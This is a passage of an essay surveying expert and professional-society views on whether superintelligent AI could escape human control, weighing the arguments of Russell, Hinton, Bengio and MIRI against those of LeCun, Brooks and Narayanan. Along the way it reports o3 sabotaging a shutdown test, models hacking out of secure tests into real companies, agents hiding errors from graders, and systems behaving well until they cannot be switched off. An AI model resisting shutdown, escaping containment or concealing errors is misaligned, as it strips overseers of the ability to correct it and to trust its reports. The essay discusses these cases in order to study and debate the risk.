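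This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The standing committee had asked the panel about life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and the panel chose eight areas to study, including transport, education and entertainment, but not superintelligence. The word "imminent" also covers only the near future. The members based their assessment on the AI of 2015 and 2016, when each application took years of specialised work and none of the approaches they considered suggested a general-purpose system. Within a decade, one language model could translate a contract, write a program and explain a blood test.

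The panel's warning about public attitudes was better supported. Its members argued that if society treated AI mainly with fear, missteps could slow the technology or drive it underground, which would impede work on making it safe.

The second study panel, chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University, published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. Its tone was more worried than the first panel's, and its members said it was urgent to think seriously about the risks that wide use of AI was revealing. They were most concerned about existing dangers, such as disinformation, discrimination and too much faith in technical solutions to social problems.

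### AAAI's second panel

In 2024 Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, recruited 24 researchers for a new study of the field. Seven of them had served on the 2009 panel, including Horvitz and Selman. AAAI published their report in March, with chapters on 17 subjects (AAAI, 2025).

Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell led the chapter on ethics and safety. In 2009 the panel had associated fears about loss of control with novels, films and futurists. Conitzer and Russell called loss of control the "obvious consequence of making machines more capable than humans" and quoted Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control. They thought it very likely that advanced systems would pursue aims different from people's, and they described current alignment methods as "extremely brittle". Their open research questions included what the early warning signs of AI escaping human control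 might be.

Conitzer and Russell also attributed researchers' earlier silence to the field's broken promises. Before deep learning, even many machine learning researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence", and they left speculation about the future to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. If this is right, some of the scepticism of 2009 may have come from professional caution as well as from what researchers believed about machines.

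AAAI as a whole had not adopted this view. The report's findings are the opinions of its panel members, and Russell was already one of the best-known critics of uncontrolled AI development when Rossi chose him. The chapter might have been quite different with other chairs.

The accompanying survey covered a wider group of 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. When asked about ethical challenges, 75% picked misinformation and 59% picked privacy. A majority (56%) wanted more coordination between people who study present harms and those who study long-term risks.

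In the best-known result, reported by van der Weij on the discussion forum LessWrong, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the prediction by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AGI could come as early as 2026. It took the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up" large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

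The question covered all current approaches, so it was broader than LeCun's claim. It was not about dates, so someone could consistently answer "very unlikely" whether they expected a new method to deliver AGI within two years or in 2200. The answers also don't measure whether respondents think AGI would be dangerous. Respondents answered in early 2025 at the latest, and "current approaches" meant those of that time.

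The 76% covers only the respondents who answered the questions on AGI, probably far fewer than all 475. Respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on, so the people who answered on AGI had chosen that subject themselves. About 55% of respondents chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, such as robots. Roughly a third seem to have answered on ethics and safety, because most of the percentages for that subject come out as whole numbers of people if about 160 answered.

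Other answers suggest a profession that is neither complacent nor alarmed. According to van der Weij, 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The Decoder, a news site, reported that 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private companies developed it, while 70% opposed halting research until full safety mechanisms existed. These three views are compatible, but acting on them would require governments to take control of a technology that private firms are competing to build.

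In December 2025 Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos debated AGI in the first of a series of videos based on the report, as described in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The One Hundred Year Study's next five-yearly report came out in 2026. That November, AIhub described it as a report on how AI has entered the mainstream.

### Computing and engineering societies, and an international report

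The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists, asks members to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. It also asks them to keep reassessing any system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict, or else not deploy it. The code does not mention superintelligence, but read literally, the second request is demanding for frontier AI developers, who often discover what a model can do only after training it.

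The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) included a chapter on general AI and superintelligence in the first draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, released in December 2016. The chapter's committee warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems pursue more complex goals with more autonomy, and that engineers might find it hard to add safety to such systems later. Three months earlier, Stone's panel had found no imminent threat. The two positions are compatible because the IEEE committee was writing about systems that did not yet exist.

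More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. It is not the work of a professional society, but over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It noted that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. This makes it harder to establish in advance how a complex system will behave, which the 2009 panel had asked for.

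## The view that superintelligence could escape human control

Conitzer and Russell called loss of control the obvious consequence of making machines more capable than people, though many of their colleagues disagree. The usual argument for their claim begins with the fact that developers train AI systems instead of specifying what they will do. Training may give a system aims that nobody intended, and most aims give a system reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources. A system far more capable than people could succeed at both, and competition discourages developers from taking enough care to prevent this.

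The argument is about systems that do not exist yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, calls the risk from existing models "low" but worries about AI that has improved itself, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026).

### How training can produce the wrong aim

Developers build a language model as a network with billions of adjustable numbers and train it to predict text, rather than writing out every step as they would for a payroll program. They then use reinforcement learning, which changes the numbers to make behaviour that earned a high score more likely. The developers choose the scores, but they can't simply read the system's aims from the numbers.

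*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, describes two ways training can go wrong. The scores used to train the system may reward something the developers did not want. Even if the scores are right, the system may learn a different aim that happened to earn the same scores during training.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues used a simple video game to show that an AI can learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

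Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its nonprofit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that training agents to get as much reward as they can might lead them to seek power, undermine human control and "cover up their tracks". For example, if graders miss hidden errors, an agent that hides its errors will score better than one that admits them.

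Christiano thinks recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical possibility. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic on models from several developers that hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies without being asked to. These incidents show that AI systems sometimes cross serious limits, but not that the systems had any lasting aim beyond the task they were doing.

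A system can understand what people want without pursuing it, as a con man understands his victim. This is a reply to the objection that language models already understand what people mean, and so would not misread an instruction as badly as the argument supposes. Marks says that nobody can yet align AI systems reliably, and that existing methods only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, makes a better objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He disputes the assumption that an AI system must pursue a single, narrow goal, since real models pick up a range of human-like traits from their training text. This counts against the claim that AI will inevitably seek power. But he warns that a system with an odd or unstable mixture of traits could also be dangerous.

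### Instrumental convergence

The usual example of a goal that goes wrong is making paper clips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in 2003, and Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* used it again in September 2026. In the example, a factory owner tells a superintelligent system to make as many paper clips as possible. The system acquires more steel and money so that it can make more clips. It also prevents the owner from switching it off, because that would stop production. Eventually it takes steel that people need for bridges and hospitals. It does this because leaving people in charge would mean fewer clips, even though it doesn't hate them.

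Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Systems with very different final goals have reason to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If the owner had asked for cancer cures instead, the system would still need money and computers, and a shutdown would still keep it from finishing the work.

Yann LeCun and other critics reply that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that machines have no such history. They may well be right about the history, but the argument that AI could escape human control does not rely on human-like drives. Stuart Russell points out that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being shut off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Samuel made much the same point in 1960 when he allowed that a machine could have "subsidiary" intentions derived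 from its instructions. The argument does require a system that pursues its goal persistently, though, and a program that answers one question and stops would have little reason to acquire resources such as a steel mill.

The idea also has some mathematical support. For example, an agent may be able to either shut down or keep running and reach any one of nine other outcomes. If someone assigns values to all ten outcomes at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the best one requires avoiding shutdown. Alex Turner and colleagues generalised this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), proving that in many simple environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

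The theorem applies to agents that perfectly pursue randomly chosen goals. Developers do not choose goals at random, and trained networks do not pursue goals perfectly. Turner himself later warned against using the result to predict how trained systems will behave.

Experiments have not settled the matter either. In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, gave OpenAI's model o3 maths problems and warned it that a shutdown was coming. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown, despite an instruction to allow it. Neel Nanda and a colleague at Google DeepMind repeated the test with a clearer instruction that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the model stopped resisting. That suggests the model was resolving a conflict between two instructions rather than protecting itself.

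### Whether such a system could succeed

An AI system with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe only if people couldn't stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, argues that AI will not stay near the human level for long. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human.

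Go suits AI unusually well because its rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games against itself. A drug trial takes months however fast the system is, and a system can't fight millions of practice wars. But it might not need to, because it could pay people to work for it, deceive them, or break into computers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what current systems would have to do much better, including planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

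Superintelligence would make Wiener's problem with the off switch worse, because a system that expected to be shut down would have reason to behave well until nobody could shut it down. Developers could then learn little from good behaviour in tests, particularly if the system could recognise a test.

A company that takes a risk keeps the profits if all goes well, but everyone shares the loss if it doesn't. This weakens McCarthy's 1973 reassurance that nobody would gain from building an uncontrollable machine. In February 2026, Russell described an "arms race" between technology companies to the news agency AFP (Fortune, 2026). He also told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that the heads of leading companies say in private, "I wish I could stop". Nobody can check private remarks, but Marks gives a similar account from inside Anthropic, saying that companies keep building because of commercial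 pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If every company thinks its rivals are more careless, each can regard its own haste as the safer choice.

### Russell's argument about fixed objectives

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, blames how the field defines its task. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes the usual approach as building machines that pursue a fixed objective as well as they can. He argues that the more capable such a machine is, the more damage it will do to anything people left out of the objective. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do.

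Russell and several colleagues worked out why such a machine would not disable its off switch. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine proposes the action and lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if *U* is the action's uncertain value to the owner, deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), the better of acting at once and switching off.

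A machine that is certain that *U* is 10 expects no benefit from asking its owner. It even has a reason to disable the switch, since the owner might press it by mistake.

The proof assumes that the owner knows which actions are good. If the machine calculates that the owner often chooses badly, deferring may no longer be its best choice. A machine that learned enough about its owner would also lose the uncertainty that made it defer. The proposal does not fully fit current AI either, because developers give language models instructions in ordinary language, and nobody knows how to make sure that training produces the kind of uncertainty Russell wants.

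### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on deep learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. In 2023, both began to warn publicly that humans could lose control of advanced AI.

Hinton had assumed that neural networks would improve as they became more like brains. By the spring of 2023 he suspected they might already have a better way of learning than brains do. The largest language models had roughly a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but held far more knowledge than any one person. Identical copies of a network can also train on different material and then share what they learn by combining the changes to their connections, whereas people have to explain things to each other. Hinton had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He gave up that estimate, and in May he left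 Google so that he could speak freely.

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Bengio was shaken by how well it used language. He had thought human-level AI was decades away or more, but now thought it might take only a few years. He has written about how hard it was to accept that his life's work might do great harm.

Both changed their minds about how soon the problem of control would arrive. They didn't need a new argument about control, because Turing, Wiener and Good had made the main ones decades earlier. Both are experts in neural networks, which gives them more authority on timing than on whether a superintelligence would obey people.

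Hinton argues that there are hardly any cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He cites a baby as an exception, because evolution gave its mother instincts to respond to its cries. In 2025 he suggested that developers try to build something like maternal instincts into AI.

People often govern others who are cleverer than they are. A brilliant physicist, for example, pays taxes to a government of ordinary politicians. Hinton can reply that the difference in intelligence between them is tiny. But the physicist also obeys because the government has courts and police, and because she needs other people for food and wages. Whether AI would depend on people in a similar way is a separate question from how intelligent it is.

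In September 2026 Hinton said that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Axios gives his recent range as 10% to 20% and quotes him saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". His guesses have varied, and MIRI quotes one of 10% over 20 years and another, from April 2024, of more than 50%. In 2024 he said he usually gave a figure lower than his own estimate because other people he knew thought the risk was smaller.

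### Bengio's alternative to agents

Bengio thinks the danger comes from systems that combine great intelligence with goals they act on. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio warned machines with their own "preservation goals" could cause human extinction within ten years. Bengio therefore proposes building highly intelligent systems without goals to act on.

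In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a system they call Scientist AI, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. One part of the system would propose theories to explain its data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system would not pursue goals. People could use it for research or as a check on AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the agent could not go ahead if the probability was too high.

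Customers, however, mostly want AI that does the work. A company could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer. To serve as a check on agents, the predictor would also have to foresee what machines at least as capable as itself might do.

Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of this work. He was optimistic about the method, which companies would still have to adopt.

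### MIRI's claim that catastrophe is the expected result

Hinton and Bengio think AI may escape human control. MIRI's researchers think superintelligence built with current methods almost certainly would, and that "the expected outcome is human extinction". In *The Problem*, MIRI's leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

They are so confident because they think training is a very poor way to choose a system's aims. Their favourite comparison is with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who wanted sex, sweet food and status, and who then invented contraception. MIRI expects training to miss its target similarly. It also thinks that very few of the aims a superintelligence might have would leave people alive, and that nobody would get a second attempt after the first serious failure.

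Unlike natural selection, AI developers can to some extent examine the minds they produce and plan ahead, so dog breeding may be a better comparison. Breeders wanted tame animals and mostly got them, but the comparison is limited because a superintelligence, unlike a dog, would be more intelligent than the people who made it.

MIRI's figure also requires great confidence in every step of its argument. If five independent steps each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. For that chance to reach 90%, each step would need a probability of about 98%. MIRI can answer that simple multiplication is misleading because the steps are not independent and there is more than one route to disaster, but it then has to show that the other routes are likely too.

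### Losing control without a revolt

Some researchers think people could lose control even if no AI system ever disobeyed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people could lose control gradually.

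Some researchers argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably content, while one that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens more easily. If AI did nearly all the work, including the work of soldiers and officials, every government could be in the position of an oil state. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't, so people might hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take back control.

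This resembles Weizenbaum's fear that people would hand decisions over to computers. Alignment in the usual sense would not be enough to prevent it, because every system could be doing what its owner asked. The argument is weakest where it assumes people would not react in time, since the process is slow. Citizens who saw their influence shrinking could vote to restrict AI while their votes still counted, so the argument depends on competition being strong enough to prevent this.

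### The estimates of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Later that month, The Jerusalem Post reported that Nanda called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high".

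Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, gave his figure at a summit in October. He called it an intuitive judgment, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. Christiano gave several figures. After his September statement, he spoke at a lecture in Toronto, which Wilkins (2026) describes with some scorn in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, and then on a podcast, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

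| Researcher and month | Event | Time span | Probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% | Nolan |
| Nanda, September | AI causes human extinction | None reported | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% | Christiano |
| Christiano, September | The same | Three years | 15% | Christiano |
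| Christiano, November | Misaligned AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | Perhaps 20% | Wilkins |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Constantin |
| Turner, September | AI takeover | None reported | About one in three | EconoTimes |
| Turner, October | AI kills humanity | Ten years | One in three | EconoTimes |

Averaging these figures would not give the probability of any specific event. Turner gave the same number in both answers, but they are about different events, since people could survive an AI takeover. Hubinger and Nanda gave minimums, so their actual estimates could be much higher.

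Adjusting for the time spans does not solve the problem, because the yearly risk may change. A constant risk of 4% a year adds up to about 11.5% over three years, so Christiano's 15% implies that he expects the yearly risk to rise. Anyone who divided Hubinger's ten-year figure by ten would be assuming a constant yearly risk.

The figures also depend on what companies and governments do. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He allows for some caution in his other estimates, and MIRI assumes in its 90% estimate that governments do not intervene.

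These opinions are also not independent. Nanda and Turner co-authored Shah and colleagues' paper, and all four men have worked on AI safety for years. Some researchers, like Hinton, had already adjusted their estimates for what others think, so an average would count those opinions twice. And researchers who think the risk is negligible had less reason to announce a number that autumn.

It is unclear how far Christiano's view moved between September and November. He probably raised his estimate, since he cited hundreds of new mathematical results by AI systems as a reason for greater concern. But someone thinking in ratios could call 4% "more like" 10% than 1%, because 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Christiano wrote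 in September that his numbers conveyed roughly how big he thought the problem was and had no model behind them.

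## The view that fear of superintelligence is unfounded or premature

Yann LeCun does not share Hinton's and Bengio's fear. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

Some sceptics think today's methods can't produce a superintelligence. Others expect very capable machines, but either see no reason why they would seek power or think society will adopt them slowly. The AI results of 2026 seriously weaken some of these arguments but have little effect on others.

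### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, gave the best-known version of the claim that worrying about superintelligence is premature. In March 2015, when he was chief scientist at Baidu, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His point was that nobody had set foot on the planet, so there was nothing useful to do yet about crowding there.

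Ng's joke rests on an argument McCarthy made in 1973, that people can't design controls for a technology before they know how it works. Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that Ng had the wrong comparison, and that AI researchers were more like people planning to move the human race to Mars without asking what anyone would breathe there. Russell's comparison fits better now, because several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence.

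Ng later changed his argument more than his conclusion. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, he answered that AI would help people survive pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so its development should speed up. That argument is about AI's benefits and doesn't depend on how near superintelligence is. He also thought companies were using the term AGI too loosely, and in January 2026 he proposed a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge gives a computer several days of the remote work a skilled professional does. It is unclear whether he would still use the Mars comparison, but it no longer fits a field in which some leading researchers expect superhuman AI within a few years.

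### What language models may lack

LeCun's case against current methods starts from the fact that a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. He thinks intelligence needs a "world model", an internal simulation of what would happen if one acted. Planning, in his view, means trying out actions in the simulation and choosing the one with the best predicted result. For example, a person about to pull a tablecloth can foresee the glasses falling and decide to move them first. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how LeCun left Meta to build systems with world models at his own company, AMI Labs. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he said in an April 2026 lecture that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well.

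LeCun supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes a second, for a total of 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or about 10¹⁴ bytes. The largest language models train on a similar quantity of text, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read, yet the child understands falling objects far better than a robot does. LeCun concludes that text alone will not be enough. However, children born blind also acquire common sense, with much less data, which weakens the comparison.

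LeCun's other calculation led to the testable prediction that long chains of reasoning would nearly always fail. It assumes that each word a model writes has a small probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the model can't find its way back. An answer of *n* words then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand and *n* is 5,000, that probability is about 0.7%.

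LeCun's formula wrongly assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. A model can notice a mistake and go back, and a proof checker will catch those the model misses. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

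This was not a single lucky case, since in October OpenAI had released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching through cases. AI agents also complete software projects that take skilled people days. Together, this evidence refutes the broad claim that systems built on language models can't reason or plan over long stretches.

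LeCun now makes a narrower claim. In Seoul that October, he said that predicting the next word works very well for code and mathematics, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict. He said a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, 2026).

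He is right that robots lag far behind. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but their makers needed years of work and millions of miles of data. This gap is weak evidence of safety, though, because a dangerous system that couldn't drive could pay a person to do it.

LeCun also argues that current methods lack something necessary, which he is trying to supply himself. On October 29 he and Randall Balestriero published a study reporting that a small model well supplied with data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. If the result holds up more widely, it gives reason to expect progress from new methods as well as to doubt the old ones. LeCun expects that progress to take a long time. Asked earlier in the year whether superintelligence was close, he answered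 "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). But if AMI Labs succeeds sooner, his argument will no longer be a reason for calm.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, bases her doubt on common sense. She argues that people understand the world through concepts they can apply to unfamiliar situations, and that a machine can give right answers without such concepts. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis tested this with letter puzzles, such as what *ijkl* should change to if *abcd* changes to *abce*. People and language models both did well. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order, people still did well but the models did much worse.

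Later models narrowed the gap. In 2025 Mitchell and other colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 visual puzzles in text form, and it solved them about as accurately as people. They also asked for the rule behind each answer, and o3's rules relied on surface features of the examples more often than people's did. Asking for the rule is a better test than the usual benchmark, because two solvers with the same score may do very differently on the next problem. The result supports the view that models are still less dependable than their scores suggest, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. Many researchers who worry about AI are afraid of powerful systems that don't reliably understand what people mean.

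The most serious remaining doubt about capability is whether success in mathematics will carry over to work that computers can't check. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised it the day after OpenAI's release, writing that the system might be a real step toward AGI or might only exploit Lean "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever" (Marcus, 2026, *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*). Nobody has settled this, but computers can also check many results outside mathematics, including whether a program runs correctly, a chip design works or a break-in to a computer succeeds.

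### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun's other main argument would apply even to a machine that could do everything. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced the wish to dominate to people's evolution as social animals, not to their intelligence. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are nearly as clever as chimpanzees but live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling each other. Among people, too, the cleverest are seldom the most eager for power.

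Designers would also choose the machine's objectives. In LeCun's proposed design, the system uses its world model to predict the result of each possible plan *a*, then picks the plan with the lowest *T*(*a*) + *G*(*a*), where *T* measures how far the plan falls short of the task and *G* is a penalty for breaking a guardrail. A kitchen robot might have a heavy penalty for swinging its arm while holding a knife near people. The designers build the guardrails in, so users can't persuade the robot to ignore them, as they can with a chatbot. LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails by trial and error, as they did with jet engines.

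Critics of this view usually cite instrumental convergence, which Russell illustrates with his coffee robot. LeCun answered that designers would add a penalty for resisting shutdown. So the two men mostly disagree about whether anyone can write *G* well enough. A penalty for knife injuries is fairly easy to write, but one for gaining improper influence over people is much harder. A capable planner will find whatever the penalties leave out, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory. The comparison with jet engines also assumes that engineers survive each failure and learn from it.

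The mathematical results are not relevant to these arguments, because a machine can prove a theorem without wanting anything. The recent incidents in which models hacked their way out of tests provide evidence both for and against them. The models showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone, which fits LeCun's view of motives. But their developers had tried and failed to train them to respect limits, which is a reason not to be too confident that engineering can keep AI under control.

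LeCun can reply that those were language models, which he has never thought controllable. In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that agents built on them were "a recipe for disaster", according to a summary of the interview in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). His position is consistent, but it makes his reassurance conditional, because the guardrails he proposes are for a kind of machine that the leading companies are not building. His "zero concerns" are justified only if language models stall well short of superintelligence and whatever replaces them has guardrails that work. Such a stall became much less likely in the autumn of 2026.

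### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued that forecasters overestimate AI because they see a machine perform one task and assume it has the competence a person would need to do the same. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) gives the example of a program that correctly labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. We could assume that a person who said this also knew roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it is edible, but the program could not answer those questions.

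Any current chatbot can answer the questions about frisbees, but the mistake that example illustrates is still easy to make. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes two ways an AI agent could be 70% accurate. It might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case a business could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on three attempts in ten at any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. When Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately in models from three companies over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

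Brooks also thinks forecasters ignore how slowly equipment changes. Factories keep machines for decades, and he noted in 2017 that even Tesla was hiring technicians for controllers whose software imitates the electrical relays used in much older factories. His current forecasts run to 2036. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) names Waymo and Zoox as the only companies that will decide whether driverless cars succeed in the United States, and he intends to judge them by how often humans have to intervene.

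Brooks has a good record of forecasting physical machines, and it deserves some weight. But forecasts can fail in ways other than excess optimism. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035 (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Brooks is dropping the long tables of dated predictions he began in 2018, partly because many things have gone in directions nobody expected (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

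Brooks also argued that superintelligence would not take anyone by surprise, because people would first have to deal with less intelligent and less hostile machines, and would learn from them. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson remembers this as the common view among his colleagues twenty years ago. They said they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment or solved one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that "the wild prophecies have come true" and complains of sceptics who respond by choosing a new test. Brooks was right that there would be warnings, but his reassurance also depended on people having the time and the will to act on them.

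### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. Both changed nearly everything, but they took decades to do it and stayed under human control. The argument, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, does not depend on AI being weak.

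"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method, the building of products and their adoption, each of which has its own speed limit. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory around many small motors, which took about a generation.

Narayanan uses programming as a present-day example. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes writing and debugging a hundred times faster, the whole job still takes about 67% of the old time (2/3 + 1/300), so the engineer is only about one and a half times as fast.

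The calculation is correct, but it assumes that AI speeds up nothing else. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. If an AI system can also question the customer and test the product, it speeds up the other two-thirds of the work too. This reply is strong where the bottleneck is human labour, but weaker where it is time or law. Narayanan notes that new treatments can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, and even a brilliant AI system would have to wait for the patients' results.

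Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. Some tasks, such as predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, have limits that no intelligence can overcome. In others, Narayanan says, people are limited more by their tools than by their brains, so better AI makes people more capable too. He hopes that people using AI will stay ahead of AI acting alone. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but the programs kept improving and the human partner now adds very little.

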